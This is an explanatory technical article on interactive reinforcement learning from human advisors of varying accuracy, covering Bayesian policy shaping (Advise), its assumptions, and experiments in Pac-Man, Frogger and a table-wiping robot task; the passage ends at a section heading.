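# Modelling advisor accuracy and consistency in interactive reinforcement learning

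## What does it mean to learn from an advisor who is sometimes wrong?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, using a numerical score that the task returns. In interactive reinforcement learning, the program (the learner, or agent) also gets help from an advisor, usually a person, who comments on its actions or suggests what to do next. Because advisors make mistakes, it helps to estimate how often the advisor is right, so that the learner can use the good advice without picking up all the mistakes.

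In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 volunteers each watch five-minute videos of Pac-Man on a small board. Pac-Man paused after every move, and the volunteer could press "c" for a correct action, "b" for a bad one, or nothing. The labels then went to a program learning to play the same boards.

The *state* is the situation the learner has to act in, which here consists of Pac-Man's position, the position and heading of any ghost, and the food pellets still on the board. The *actions* are up, down, left and right. The *environment reward* is the game's own score, which adds 500 points for clearing the board and 10 for each pellet, and subtracts 500 for dying and 1 for each time step. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in every state, or a probability for each action. The optimal policy earns the most reward over the long run.

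A *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the learner's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and playing well afterwards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning, the algorithm in this experiment, corrects the estimate after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate. Cederborg and colleagues used α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and the learner reaches the last pellet by chance, for 509 points in all. The Q-value of that move rises to about 25. The Q-value of the move before it doesn't rise until the learner next passes through the same position, and then it rises by about 1 point. Learning from the score alone is slow, and a few well-placed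 labels can greatly reduce the number of games needed.

Because its estimates may be wrong, the learner must also try actions that currently look worse, which is called *exploration*. In the Pac-Man experiment, the learner chose actions at random but favoured those with higher Q-values. An action whose Q-value was 1.5 points higher than another's was about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

### Forms of advice

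Pressing "c" or "b" gives the learner *evaluative feedback*, a label on an action it has just taken. *Action advice* names an action to take in the current state, such as "go left". A *preference* is a judgement that one of two behaviours is better, typically made after watching two short clips. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, similarly distinguish guidance about future actions from feedback about past ones. They also find that the field uses these terms inconsistently. Some papers count evaluative feedback as "advice", and some use "feedback" for corrections that name the right action.

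Action advice carries more information per message, but the advisor has to know what to do. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) points out that a trainer can sometimes see that an agent did badly without being able to say why, and that simply saying "wrong" is then much easier. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the advisor to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete without matching the athlete's skill. Preferences take even less effort to give. An earlier survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), describes experiments in which people compared clips of one or two seconds and feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions was enough.

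### Where advice enters the learning

Suppose a volunteer presses "c" after Pac-Man moves left. The learner could add a bonus to the reward, as if the move had scored 10 extra points. It could raise Q(s, left) directly. Or it could leave the reward and the Q-values alone and choose left more often in that state.

How a learner uses advice matters most when the advice is wrong. If the learner gets a bonus every time it makes the advised move, the bonus changes the task, and Q-learning will settle on the best policy for the changed task however long it runs. A one-off change to a Q-value does less harm. The update rule spreads the change to earlier moves, but later experience of the real reward corrects it. Advice that affects only the choice of action does not distort the Q-values, but the learner may keep making a bad move for as long as the advice outweighs them.

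Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues compared several such schemes in *Policy Shaping*. Their "reward shaping" learner added a weighted feedback term to the environment reward, while "action biasing" added the term to the Q-value only when choosing an action. Both require the designer to set how many points "right" is worth, because the feedback doesn't specify it. They tried 1, 10, 100 and 1000, and for reward shaping the best value was 100 in Pac-Man but 1 in Frogger, a road-crossing game that also gave 500 points for winning.

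### Why "right" is not a reward

Even with a good exchange rate, a bonus can change which behaviour scores highest. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 39 people trained virtual dogs to walk to a house along a path and keep out of the garden. They responded to single steps on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). On average they rewarded steps along the path and punished steps into the garden. However, a dog could also walk a six-step loop, going up the path, turning off and returning to the start through the garden. For 36 of the 39 people, the rewards on this loop outweighed the punishments, by 1.20 on average. A dog that cared only about its long-run total would do better to keep circling than to go into the house. When 37 other people trained a single dog over eight simulated days, 24 of them still gave the loop a positive total.

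Ho and colleagues conclude that most people use praise to comment on the learner's action and do not expect the learner to collect it as a reward. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later compared the same two hypotheses in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* and reached the same conclusion.

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the positive circuits problem and tested how it affects a learner. In one experiment, an algorithm maximised the feedback predicted by models of 19 trainers on the mountain car task, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. With γ = 1, so that future praise counted in full, the car never reached the top under any of the 19 models. In a second experiment, in a grid maze, 35 of the 42 reward models learned from trainers contained at least one loop with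 a net gain in reward. Neither experiment included an environment reward for reaching the goal, so these results apply to human labels as the *only* reward. When the labels are mixed with a game score, the damage depends on how heavily the labels are weighted relative to the score.

Adding reward is safe if the added reward is potential-based. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known "bugs" of this sort to added rewards that are not. A potential gives each state a number Φ(s), and the added reward for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). With γ = 1, these terms cancel around any closed loop, so circling earns nothing extra. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states the classical guarantee in the same form, for a potential that does not change over time. A person who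 gives reward by pressing buttons has no particular reason to keep to this form.

Much of the field's history is a move away from treating feedback as reward. Najar and Chetouani trace the idea of teaching a machine by telling it things to Alan Turing in 1950 and to John McCarthy's proposed "Advice Taker" of 1959. Early human-reward agents, such as Charles Isbell and colleagues' Cobot, a software character in an online social world, used people's approval as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) recounts that later researchers found it more efficient to use such critique as information about the policy. An important step was Knox and Stone's TAMER (2009), which fits a model that predicts what feedback the person would give to each action in each state, corrects the model whenever feedback arrives, and takes the action with the highest prediction.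 It uses no environment reward and does not add up future feedback, on the assumption that the person has already weighed the action's long-term effects. This also removes the incentive to go in circles collecting approval. Knox and Stone's *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) then used environment reward alongside the feedback. In 2013 Griffith and colleagues proposed *policy shaping*, which treats a label as evidence about which action is best and never as reward. Their algorithm, Advise, turns counts of "right" and "wrong" labels into a probability for each action.

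### Accuracy, feedback likelihood and self-consistency

A learner that treats labels as evidence needs to know how reliable they are. Griffith and colleagues describe the advisor with two numbers. *Accuracy*, C, is the probability that a label agrees with the optimal policy. When the advisor gives a label, it calls an optimal action "right" with probability C and any other action "wrong" with the same probability. *Feedback likelihood*, L, is the probability that the advisor gives a label after an action. The Pac-Man volunteers were silent 30% of the time, so their L was about 0.7. If a learner takes an action 100 times under an advisor with L = 0.1 and C = 0.8, it can expect ten labels, eight of them correct.

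The definition assumes that there is a single best action. Where several actions were equally good, Griffith and colleagues took 10 points off all but one of them to preserve this assumption. The definition also doesn't specify how the learner gets its value of C. Cederborg and colleagues set it to 0.7, reasoning that people's evaluations are flawed but still useful. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) write that methods that take action suggestions still typically assume the advisor's quality is known and fixed.

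Accuracy differs from *self-consistency*, which is how often an advisor gives the same answer in the same state, correct or not. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Griffith and colleagues call C "consistency", meaning consistency with the optimal policy, while elsewhere the word can mean that the advisor repeats the same advice. A volunteer who believes that ghosts are harmless will call the same fatal move correct every time, with perfect self-consistency and an accuracy of zero on that move. If errors are independent, two labels on the same action agree with probability C² + (1 − C)². This is 0.68 for both C = 0.8 and C = 0.2, so the rate of agreement alone doesn't show whether an advisor is usually right or usually wrong.

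Griffith and colleagues note that C does not measure how confident the person or the agent is that the feedback is correct. Someone can be certain every time they press "c" and still be right only six times in ten.

### Chance level

An advisor's accuracy, C, means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of guessing, which is 0.5 for right/wrong labels. By Bayes' rule, a "right" label multiplies the odds that the action is optimal by C/(1 − C). This factor is 4 when C = 0.8 and 1 when C = 0.5, so a label from an advisor who guesses leaves the odds unchanged. An advisor with C = 0.2 is as informative as one with C = 0.8 if the learner knows to reverse every label. The same is true of preferences between two options.

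Raw agreement can be misleading. If the learner already plays well 90% of the time, an advisor who presses "c" after every move will agree with the optimal policy 90% of the time and tell the learner nothing. C has to hold separately for good actions and bad ones.

An advisor who picks actions at random names the best one with probability one over the number of actions. With eight actions that is 12.5%, so an advisor who is right 30% of the time is well above chance, even though most of the advice is wrong. If the errors are spread evenly over the other seven actions, each of those is named 10% of the time. For a learner with no initial opinion, one suggestion then makes the named action three times as likely to be best as any given alternative. The probability that the named action is best is 30% after one suggestion, 56% after a second independent suggestion of the same action, and 79%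 after a third.

That calculation depends considerably on the errors being evenly spread. If the advisor names the best move 30% of the time and one particular bad move 40% of the time, a learner that counts votes will settle on the bad move.

### Where the errors come from

A single value of C lumps together errors with very different causes. The mildest is a slip, such as typing "b" instead of "c". Noise in the channel has the same effect, for instance when speech software mistakes a "yes" for a "no". Griffith and colleagues assume that all errors are of this kind, meaning that the person knows the right answer but the signal sometimes arrives garbled. Slips and noise occur at random, so they average out over repeated labels.

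Errors that come from misunderstanding the task do not average out over repeated labels. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that a person who misjudges an action in a given state may well do so again, although their algorithm treats each label as independent. If a learner assumes that each label is correct with probability C = 0.7, ten mistaken "right" labels for the same action in the same state multiply the odds in favour of that action by (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800.

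Sometimes the advisor understands the task but uses the labels for something other than what the algorithm assumes. In the first dog-training experiment of Ho and colleagues, 17 of the 39 people rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. Twelve of the 17 had mentioned going to the house when asked about the task beforehand, so most of them were probably not confused about the goal.

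The advisor may also be unable to see part of the state. A person who cannot see an obstacle will call a necessary detour wrong every time. Cederborg and colleagues cite work by Cynthia Breazeal and others that models which parts of the scene the advisor can see and interprets the criticism as applying to that partial view.

An advisor may also be wrong on purpose. Love, Ajoodha and Rosman, in *Harnessing the wisdom of an unreliable crowd for autonomous decision making*, consider a program that learns to choose medical treatments from the advice of several experts, who may sometimes be malicious. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), on preference labels from several experts, distinguishes noisy experts, whose labels have no relation to the true ranking, from adversarial ones, whose labels oppose it. The learner can make an adversarial expert's labels useful by reversing them, but this doesn't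 help with a noisy expert's labels because they contain no information about the ranking.

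## How does a Bayesian learner turn right and wrong labels into a policy?

For each action in each state, the Advise algorithm of Griffith and colleagues subtracts the number of "wrong" labels from the number of "right" ones to get a net count, Δ. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine Δ with the advisor's accuracy, C, into the probability that the action is optimal.

### From labels to a probability

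Suppose Pac-Man has moved left from the same position several times, and the advisor has called the move "right" u times and "wrong" v times. If left is the optimal move, each label is "right" with probability C. If the labels are also independent of each other, the binomial distribution gives the probability of this record:

P(labels | optimal) = K × C^u × (1 − C)^v

K is the number of orders in which the labels could have come. If left is not optimal, every "right" label is an error, so C and 1 − C change places:

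P(labels | not optimal) = K × C^v × (1 − C)^u

Bayes' rule multiplies each of these by the probability of its hypothesis before any labels arrived. Griffith and colleagues set both of these prior probabilities to one half, so they cancel, and K cancels too. Dividing through by C^v × (1 − C)^v then leaves only the net count, Δ = u − v:

P(optimal | labels) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, three "right" labels and one "wrong" label give Δ = 2 and a probability of 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. Two "right" labels alone give the same probability, and so do 51 "right" labels and 49 "wrong" ones. An advisor who is correct 80% of the time would almost never split so evenly, so the 51–49 record is good evidence that C is not 0.8. Advise doesn't use this evidence because it takes C as given.

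The formula implies that the odds that the action is optimal are (C/(1 − C))^Δ, so their logarithm is Δ × log(C/(1 − C)). Each "right" label adds log(C/(1 − C)) to the log-odds, and each "wrong" label subtracts the same amount. The table shows what this means for an optimal action. Its net count rises by 2C − 1 per label on average, because some labels are errors that cancel correct ones.

| Accuracy C | Log-odds per label | Net count needed for 99% certainty | Average number of labels to get there |
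|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 23 | 230 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 12 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 6 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 3 | 4 |

At C = 0.5, the level of guessing, the log-odds per label are zero. At C = 1 they are infinite, so one label settles whether the action is optimal. Griffith and colleagues require C to lie strictly between 0 and 1, which avoids the contradiction that would arise if a supposedly perfect advisor called the same action both "right" and "wrong". Below 0.5 the log-odds are negative, so the formula reverses the labels without a special rule. Two "right" labels from an advisor with C = 0.2 lower the probability that the action is optimal from 0.5 to 0.06.

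### One best action per state

This calculation treats each action separately, so several actions in the same state can all come out as probably optimal. With n actions there are 2^n ways of marking each one as optimal or not. Griffith and colleagues reduce these to n by assuming that exactly one action is optimal. If that action is a, then "right" labels on a are correct and "right" labels on any other action are errors. Multiplying the likelihoods for all the actions, and dropping the factors that every hypothesis shares, gives:

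P(a is best | labels) ∝ C^Δ(s,a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ(s,j) over the other actions j)

The ∝ sign means the learner still has to divide each action's weight by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) write the same policy more simply in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where each action's weight is (C/(1 − C))^Δ(s,a).

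In Pac-Man, with four possible moves and C = 0.8, one "right" label on moving left raises that move's probability from 0.25 to 0.57 and lowers each of the others to 0.14. In their reply to the paper's reviewers, Griffith and colleagues explain that they make the assumption because a "right" label on one action then also counts against the others, so the learner learns more from each label.

For example, in a state with two actions, an advisor with C = 0.8 might give A a net count of +2 and B a net count of −1. The weight of A is then 0.8² × 0.2⁻¹ = 3.2, and the weight of B is 0.8⁻¹ × 0.2² = 0.05. The odds are therefore 64 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of 0.985. The shorter form gives the same result because the counts differ by three and each unit of difference multiplies the odds by 4 (4³ = 64).

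### Where the learner's own policy comes from

The learner also receives rewards from the environment, which may favour a different action than the advisor's labels do. To weigh the two, it must also express what it has learned from rewards as a probability that each action is best. An ordinary Q-value is a single number that doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is.

*Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) replaced that number with a probability distribution, which narrows as the learner gains experience. To choose an action, the learner can draw one value at random from each action's distribution and take the action with the highest draw. The probability that it picks an action then equals the probability that the action is best. Griffith and colleagues repeat these draws many times and use the fraction of times each action has the highest draw as the learner's own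 policy, π_R.

Suppose the learner estimates the value of A at 10 points and of B at 13.7, each with a standard deviation of 5. A's sampled value is higher than B's in about 30% of draws, so π_R gives A a probability of 0.3. If more games reduce both standard deviations to 1 without changing the estimates, A's value is higher in fewer than 0.5% of draws.

These probabilities are approximate. Bayesian Q-learning treats the values of different actions and states as independent, although the value of one state depends on the values of the states it leads to. Dearden and colleagues expect real tasks to violate this assumption. Griffith and colleagues also found that the method's estimates became certain too early. They corrected this with an exploration parameter, which they tuned by hand to 0.5 for Pac-Man and 0.0001 for Frogger. This parameter is in addition to the single parameter in Advise.

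### Why multiply the two policies?

Advise multiplies the feedback policy, π_F, by the learner's own, action by action, and rescales the result so that it sums to 1:

π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_F(a)

In the example, the learner's own odds for A are 0.3 to 0.7. Multiplying by 64 gives odds of about 27 to 1, so the combined probability of A is 0.965. A net count of three was enough to override the learner's initial preference for B. Experience can still reverse the result, because once the standard deviations have shrunk to 1, the same labels give A a probability of only about 0.22.

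For the rule itself, Griffith and colleagues cite an astronomers' technical note on classifying stars and quasars. Bailer-Jones and Smith (2011), in *Combining probabilities*, show that two separate estimates of the same thing combine as follows:

P(best | labels, rewards) ∝ P(best | labels) × P(best | rewards) / P(best)

Dividing by the prior, P(best), stops the learner from counting its starting beliefs twice. If every action starts out equally likely to be best, the prior cancels, leaving the product of the two policies. A designer who builds an initial preference for some actions into both policies has to keep the division.

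One of the paper's reviewers objected that multiplication gives both sources equal weight even when one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues replied that the probabilities already account for reliability, and the arithmetic supports this. An advisor with C = 0.5 produces a flat policy, and multiplying by a flat policy changes nothing, so A stays at 0.3. Averaging the two policies would raise A to 0.4, even though the labels carry no information.

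The rule also requires the labels to be conditionally independent of the rewards the learner received, given which action is best. An advisor who watches the score and calls a move "wrong" because Pac-Man has just died breaks this condition. The learner then counts the death twice, once through the Q-values and once through the label.

Some later work under the same name uses a different calculation. Cederborg and colleagues multiply the learner's policy by the single-action probability, C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ), and then rescale. In the example, this gives A a factor of 0.94 and B a factor of 0.20, and the combined probability of A is 0.67 instead of 0.965. The difference is largest for praise. An action without labels has a factor of 0.5 and no factor can exceed 1, so praise can at most double an action's odds against an unlabelled one. Criticism has no such limit, because enough negative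 labels can push a factor arbitrarily close to zero.

Their learner's own policy also differs, because it depends only on the gaps between Q-values and not on how much experience produced them. Labels can therefore be converted into points again, which policy shaping was meant to avoid. Under their exploration rule, with C = 0.8 and the one-best-action formula, each unit of net count offsets a Q-value gap of about 2 points.

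### Which assumptions fail first

With a human advisor, the weakest assumptions are that the advisor knows the answer and that the labels are independent. The second depends on the first. A garbled signal affects each label independently, but an advisor who is mistaken about the answer may well repeat the error in the next label, as Cederborg and colleagues warned.

In Bailer-Jones and Smith's rugby example, two students sit different exams the morning after a late match. To someone who doesn't know about the match, one student's poor result makes the other's more likely, because both may have been there. Repeated labels from one person can likewise share a hidden cause, which is what that person believes about the move.

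In the extreme case, the advisor forms one opinion of each action in each state, is correct in 80% of cases, and repeats that opinion whenever asked. Repeated labels then add no information, so the probability that the opinion is correct stays at 0.8. Advise would calculate it as 0.94 after two labels and 0.999 after five. Griffith and colleagues argue that enough labels will identify the optimal policy with certainty if the advisor's accuracy is anything other than 0.5. This is true if errors are independent, but if opinions are fixed, more labels make the learner increasingly certain of a wrong opinion in 20% of cases.

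The environment reward can correct such a mistake only if the learner still tries the neglected action. After five mistaken labels, the odds against trying it are about 1,000 to 1, unless the learner's own policy favours it.

Some trainers also change their standards on purpose. A reviewer gave the example of a trainer teaching a rat to pull a chain by first rewarding it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues answered that the early labels guide exploration and that the learner's own values take over once the labels stop. This is plausible where the environment reward is informative. But the early "right" labels stay in the net count, and only an equal number of "wrong" labels can cancel them.

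Late labels can also cause errors, at least in tasks that don't pause for the advisor. Advise applies each label to the action just taken, and Griffith and colleagues left delayed labels to future work. If a quarter of the labels from an advisor with C = 0.8 are applied to the following action, and are correct there half the time, the effective accuracy falls to 0.725. This kind of delay looks like ordinary noise, and one reviewer thought Advise might therefore handle it better than competing methods.

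Delayed feedback has caused problems for other algorithms. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) found in *DQN-TAMER* that feedback could make learning worse overall when the learner treated late labels as immediate. Their method assumes a probability distribution for the delay, and worked even when the true distribution was different. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) used a similar correction, taken from Knox and Stone, which splits each piece of feedback among the most recent actions according to how likely a person is to take that long to react after each one. Advise could use these fractions in place of whole labels, since its formula does not require Δ to be a whole number. Cederborg and colleagues avoided the problem by pausing Pac-Man after every move.

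A single C for every state is also doubtful. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) reports that specialised trainers do the task better themselves but know little about states their own policy never visits. A learner visits many such states, especially early on. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, suggested estimating accuracy separately for groups of states but did not try it.

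C must also be the same for good actions as for bad ones, or "right" and "wrong" labels no longer cancel. If a lenient advisor approves 95% of optimal actions and 40% of the others, a "right" label should multiply the odds that the action is optimal by only 2.4, while a "wrong" label should divide them by 12. Cederborg and colleagues cite evidence that people give more positive than negative feedback.

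The assumption of one optimal action is false in many tasks but probably does less harm. If an advisor praises two good moves equally, Advise divides the probability between them and still rules out the bad ones. Griffith and colleagues accept that this takes more labels. The assumption does more harm when the advisor recognises only one good route, as Cederborg and colleagues' simulated advisor did, and marks winning moves on other routes as "wrong".

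### Large state spaces

Advise needs a separate count for every action in every state, so it needs states that recur. States rarely recur in a game drawn from the player's viewpoint. In *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017) trained a learner on images from a copy of the building game Minecraft. The view turned at random by up to two degrees after each action, so the same spot produced many different images. If a learner counted labels separately for each image, Δ would almost always be 0, and the formula would return 0.5.

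Lin and colleagues did not use the counts. At each step, their program explores at random, follows its neural network, or follows the advisor's current suggestion. It relies on the advisor more when the network's prediction error is high, and less when the advisor and the network have often disagreed. This copes with unreliable advice, but the learner does not apply advice from one state to similar states where the advisor gives none.

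*Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, 2021) introduced Deep Policy Shaping, which keeps the probabilities but replaces the table of counts with a neural network. The network takes the state as input and, for each action, outputs an estimate, y, of the probability that the action is optimal. Because similar states tend to produce similar outputs, a label in one state affects the estimates in others.

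The loss, which training reduces, takes the advisor's accuracy C into account. If the action is optimal with probability y, the advisor will call it "right" with probability yC + (1 − y)(1 − C). The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for a "right" label, and the negative logarithm of one minus this probability for a "wrong" label. When C = 1, this is the standard loss for yes/no classification. When C = 0.5, the probability is one half whatever y is, so the network learns nothing from the labels.

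Between these extremes, C limits how far one surprising label can move the network. Suppose the network gives an action a 1% chance of being optimal and the advisor calls it "right". The standard loss would be 4.6. With C = 0.8, the loss is 1.6 because it accounts for the chance that the advisor is mistaken.

The loss does not fully reproduce Advise, however. If the network minimises the loss on a single "right" label, y reaches 1, whereas Advise would stop at 0.8. Neighbouring labels and limits on the network's weights keep y lower in practice, but Wei and colleagues, in the longer paper *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, still warn of overfitting to noisy labels. To guard against it, they add an ensemble, a set of outputs that share most of one network and better estimate its uncertainty, and a limit that keeps every estimate within a band around 0.5. The band halves in width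 every 23,000 to 230,000 training steps, depending on the setting, until the feedback has no effect, while labels in Advise keep their weight indefinitely.

The learner then multiplies these estimates by the action probabilities of a deep Q-network, a neural network that predicts Q-values. Each output is a single-action probability, so the effect of praise has the same upper limit as in the version Cederborg and colleagues used.

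Wei and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-jointed arm that earns a reward only when its tip is very close to a target. A simulated advisor gave feedback every ten steps for the first 10,000 steps. They compared the total reward over the course of learning, averaged over 100 random settings of the training parameters, with that of a deep Q-network alone. When every label was correct, the method earned 16% more. It earned 4% more with 75% of labels correct and 2% less with 60% correct, but neither difference was statistically significant. DQN-TAMER, which has no parameter for accuracy, earned 6% less than the deep Q-network alone with 60% of labels correct, and this difference was significant.

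The comparison changes when each method uses the best of its ten settings. At 75% accuracy, Deep Policy Shaping then gained 15% over the plain network, while DQN-TAMER gained almost nothing. At 60%, DQN-TAMER was slightly ahead, but not significantly. Wei and colleagues put more weight on the untuned averages because human feedback costs too much to use for tuning. They gave their method the true accuracy in every run and left the case of a wrong value to future work.

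## How much does learning suffer as advice becomes less accurate?

A label from an advisor who is right 90% of the time carries about half as much information as a label from one who is always right. One bit is the information in a perfectly reliable answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. A label from an advisor with accuracy C carries 1 + C log₂ C + (1 − C) log₂(1 − C) bits, which is 0.53 at C = 0.9, 0.28 at C = 0.8, 0.12 at C = 0.7 and 0.007 at C = 0.55.

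Even an ideal learner would lose much of the benefit of advice with the first few errors. On average, though, it would never do worse than it would alone, because it could ignore the labels. Real learners often do worse than they would alone, sometimes much worse.

### Weights set by hand

Before Advise, designers usually converted feedback into a numerical score, gave it a weight and reduced that weight over time. Knox and Stone (2012) compared several such methods in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, and Griffith and colleagues chose three of them to compare with Advise. Each method keeps a table of feedback, H(s, a), in which "right" counts as +r and "wrong" as −r, and a table of the feedback's influence, B(s, a).

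- Reward shaping changes the environment reward to R(s, a) + B(s, a) × H(s, a).
- Action biasing leaves the reward alone and takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + B(s, a) × H(s, a).
- Control sharing takes the action with the highest H(s, a) with probability min(B(s, a), 1), and otherwise lets the learner choose as usual.

In Knox and Stone's tests, the two schemes that change only the choice of action did best. On cart pole, where a cart must keep a pole upright, reward shaping made no significant difference even at its best weight. But the tests used feedback from very few trainers and did not vary its accuracy.

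In the version that Griffith and colleagues used, B rises by 1 with every label on an action and falls by 0.001 at each time step without one. B therefore depends on how often and how recently the advisor has commented, but not on how often the advisor is right. Under control sharing, a single label gives the advice full control of the choice, and ten labels in quick succession keep it in control for about 9,000 further steps. Under action biasing with r = 100, five "right" labels add at least about 500 points to an action, as much as winning a game of Pac-Man. Under Advise with C = 0.55, the same five labels would give the action odds of only 2.7 to 1.

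### Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues compared the four methods using a simulated advisor. A person marked the best action in every state, and a program then gave labels with a chosen L and C. The Pac-Man board was 5 × 5 squares with one ghost, and the Frogger board was 4 × 4 with two cars and two water hazards. The learning curves average 500 runs of 300 games each.

The table gives the total reward over the 300 games, on a scale where 0 is the score of the same learner without advice and 1 appears to be the highest possible score. The published table has the L and C values of the two middle settings swapped, so the values here follow the paper's text and learning curves.

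| L and C | Game | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1, C = 1 | Pac-Man | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| L = 0.1, C = 1 | Pac-Man | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| | Frogger | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | Pac-Man | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| | Frogger | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
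| L = 1, C = 0.55 | Pac-Man | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 | −0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

In the last and harshest setting, the advisor comments on every move, but each label is worth less than a hundredth of a perfect one. Advise neither gains nor loses anything, which is close to the best any method could do. In Pac-Man, control sharing loses nearly three times as much as perfect play would have gained. Control sharing gives the advisor more influence with every label, so an advisor who comments constantly ends up controlling play despite knowing almost nothing.

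Inaccurate advice does much less damage in Frogger, partly because the shaping bonus r was set low, which limits how much the advice can help or harm. It was set low because reward shaping could trap the learner in endless loops when feedback was infrequent or inaccurate, and in Frogger this happened whenever r was above 1. In Pac-Man, the learner only moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost chased it away, so a larger r was usable.

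Advise did not always score highest. In Pac-Man with L = 0.5 and C = 0.8, it scored 0.13 and action biasing scored 0.25, so giving advice too much weight can help when the advice is fairly good. Griffith and colleagues suggest that enough labels arrived to make up for action biasing's excessive trust in them, and that the extra push towards the goal then helped.

The comparison also favours Advise because it received the correct value of C in each setting, while the other methods kept the weights that had worked best with perfect feedback. Griffith and colleagues respond that a designer who knew C would still not have known how to set r or the two influence parameters, and they ran a further test of action biasing with r = 500 and r = 1000. In Pac-Man, r = 1000 beat the learner without advice at C = 0.8 but fell far below it at C = 0.55, where r = 0 was best. So the best value of r depends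 on the advisor's accuracy. The test did not include small values such as 1 or 10 at C = 0.55, which would probably have done much less harm, but a designer would still need to know that the advisor was bad to choose them.

A second test used a larger version of Frogger, with 6 × 6 squares, four cars and 33,360 states, and ran for 50,000 games with L = 0.5 and C = 0.8. Advise still learned faster than the learner without advice, while the other three methods made almost no difference. In those methods, the influence of advice fades at a fixed rate per time step. The learner takes longer to return to a state on a larger board, and by then the influence may be gone. A designer could slow the fading, but would have to find the right rate again for every board. Advise has no such rate to set, but it does need a reasonable value of C. Griffith and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong value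 separately.

### When a wrong move ends the task

In Pac-Man, a bad label may make the learner lose a life or only take a detour. Mistakes are penalised more heavily in the robot task in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, where a simulated robot has to wipe both halves of a table, moving a cup out of the way as it goes. Some of its seven actions, such as trying to pick up an object while holding another, put it in a failed state. The robot then loses 1 point, as much as it earns for finishing, and the attempt ends.

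A second program, which had already learned the task, suggested actions on 25% of steps. The experimenters varied the accuracy of the suggestions and the learner's *obedience*, O, which is the probability that it follows a suggestion. With C = 1, even learners that obeyed only a quarter of the time earned far more than learners without advice. With C = 0.75, the benefit disappeared. Further runs showed that it fell steeply between these values. Learners did about as well as with perfect advice at C = 0.95, and about as well as with no advice at C = 0.8.

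Lack of information can't explain this. With seven actions and errors spread evenly across the wrong ones, one suggestion at C = 0.75 makes the suggested action 18 times as likely to be best as any other. A learner that treated suggestions as evidence could do very well with such an advisor. The learner used here either followed each suggestion or ignored it, and couldn't combine evidence from several suggestions.

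The drop is so steep because each error is a separate chance to fail, so the risk compounds over the task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, half of all wrong suggestions are fatal, and the learner always follows advice and makes no fatal mistakes of its own. With L = 0.25, it reaches the end 88% of the time at C = 0.95, but only 53% of the time at C = 0.75. If the advisor speaks on every step, survival at C = 0.75 falls to 7%.

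More frequent advice also didn't help the robot much. With C = 0.75, raising the feedback likelihood (L) from 0.25 towards 1 slightly lowered the reward. Learners that obeyed only a quarter of the time did much better than fully obedient ones when accuracy was low, and worse when it was high. Obedience (O) and feedback likelihood have the same effect here, since the advisor decides on a share L × O of the steps. Lowering either one makes the learner follow less advice, without separating good suggestions from bad.

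*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) similarly recommends, for a software engineering task, that advisors say more when they are certain and less when they are not. Its results only partly support this. A simulated advisor that was free to advise everywhere earned the most reward at every level of uncertainty except zero.

### When advice only steers exploration

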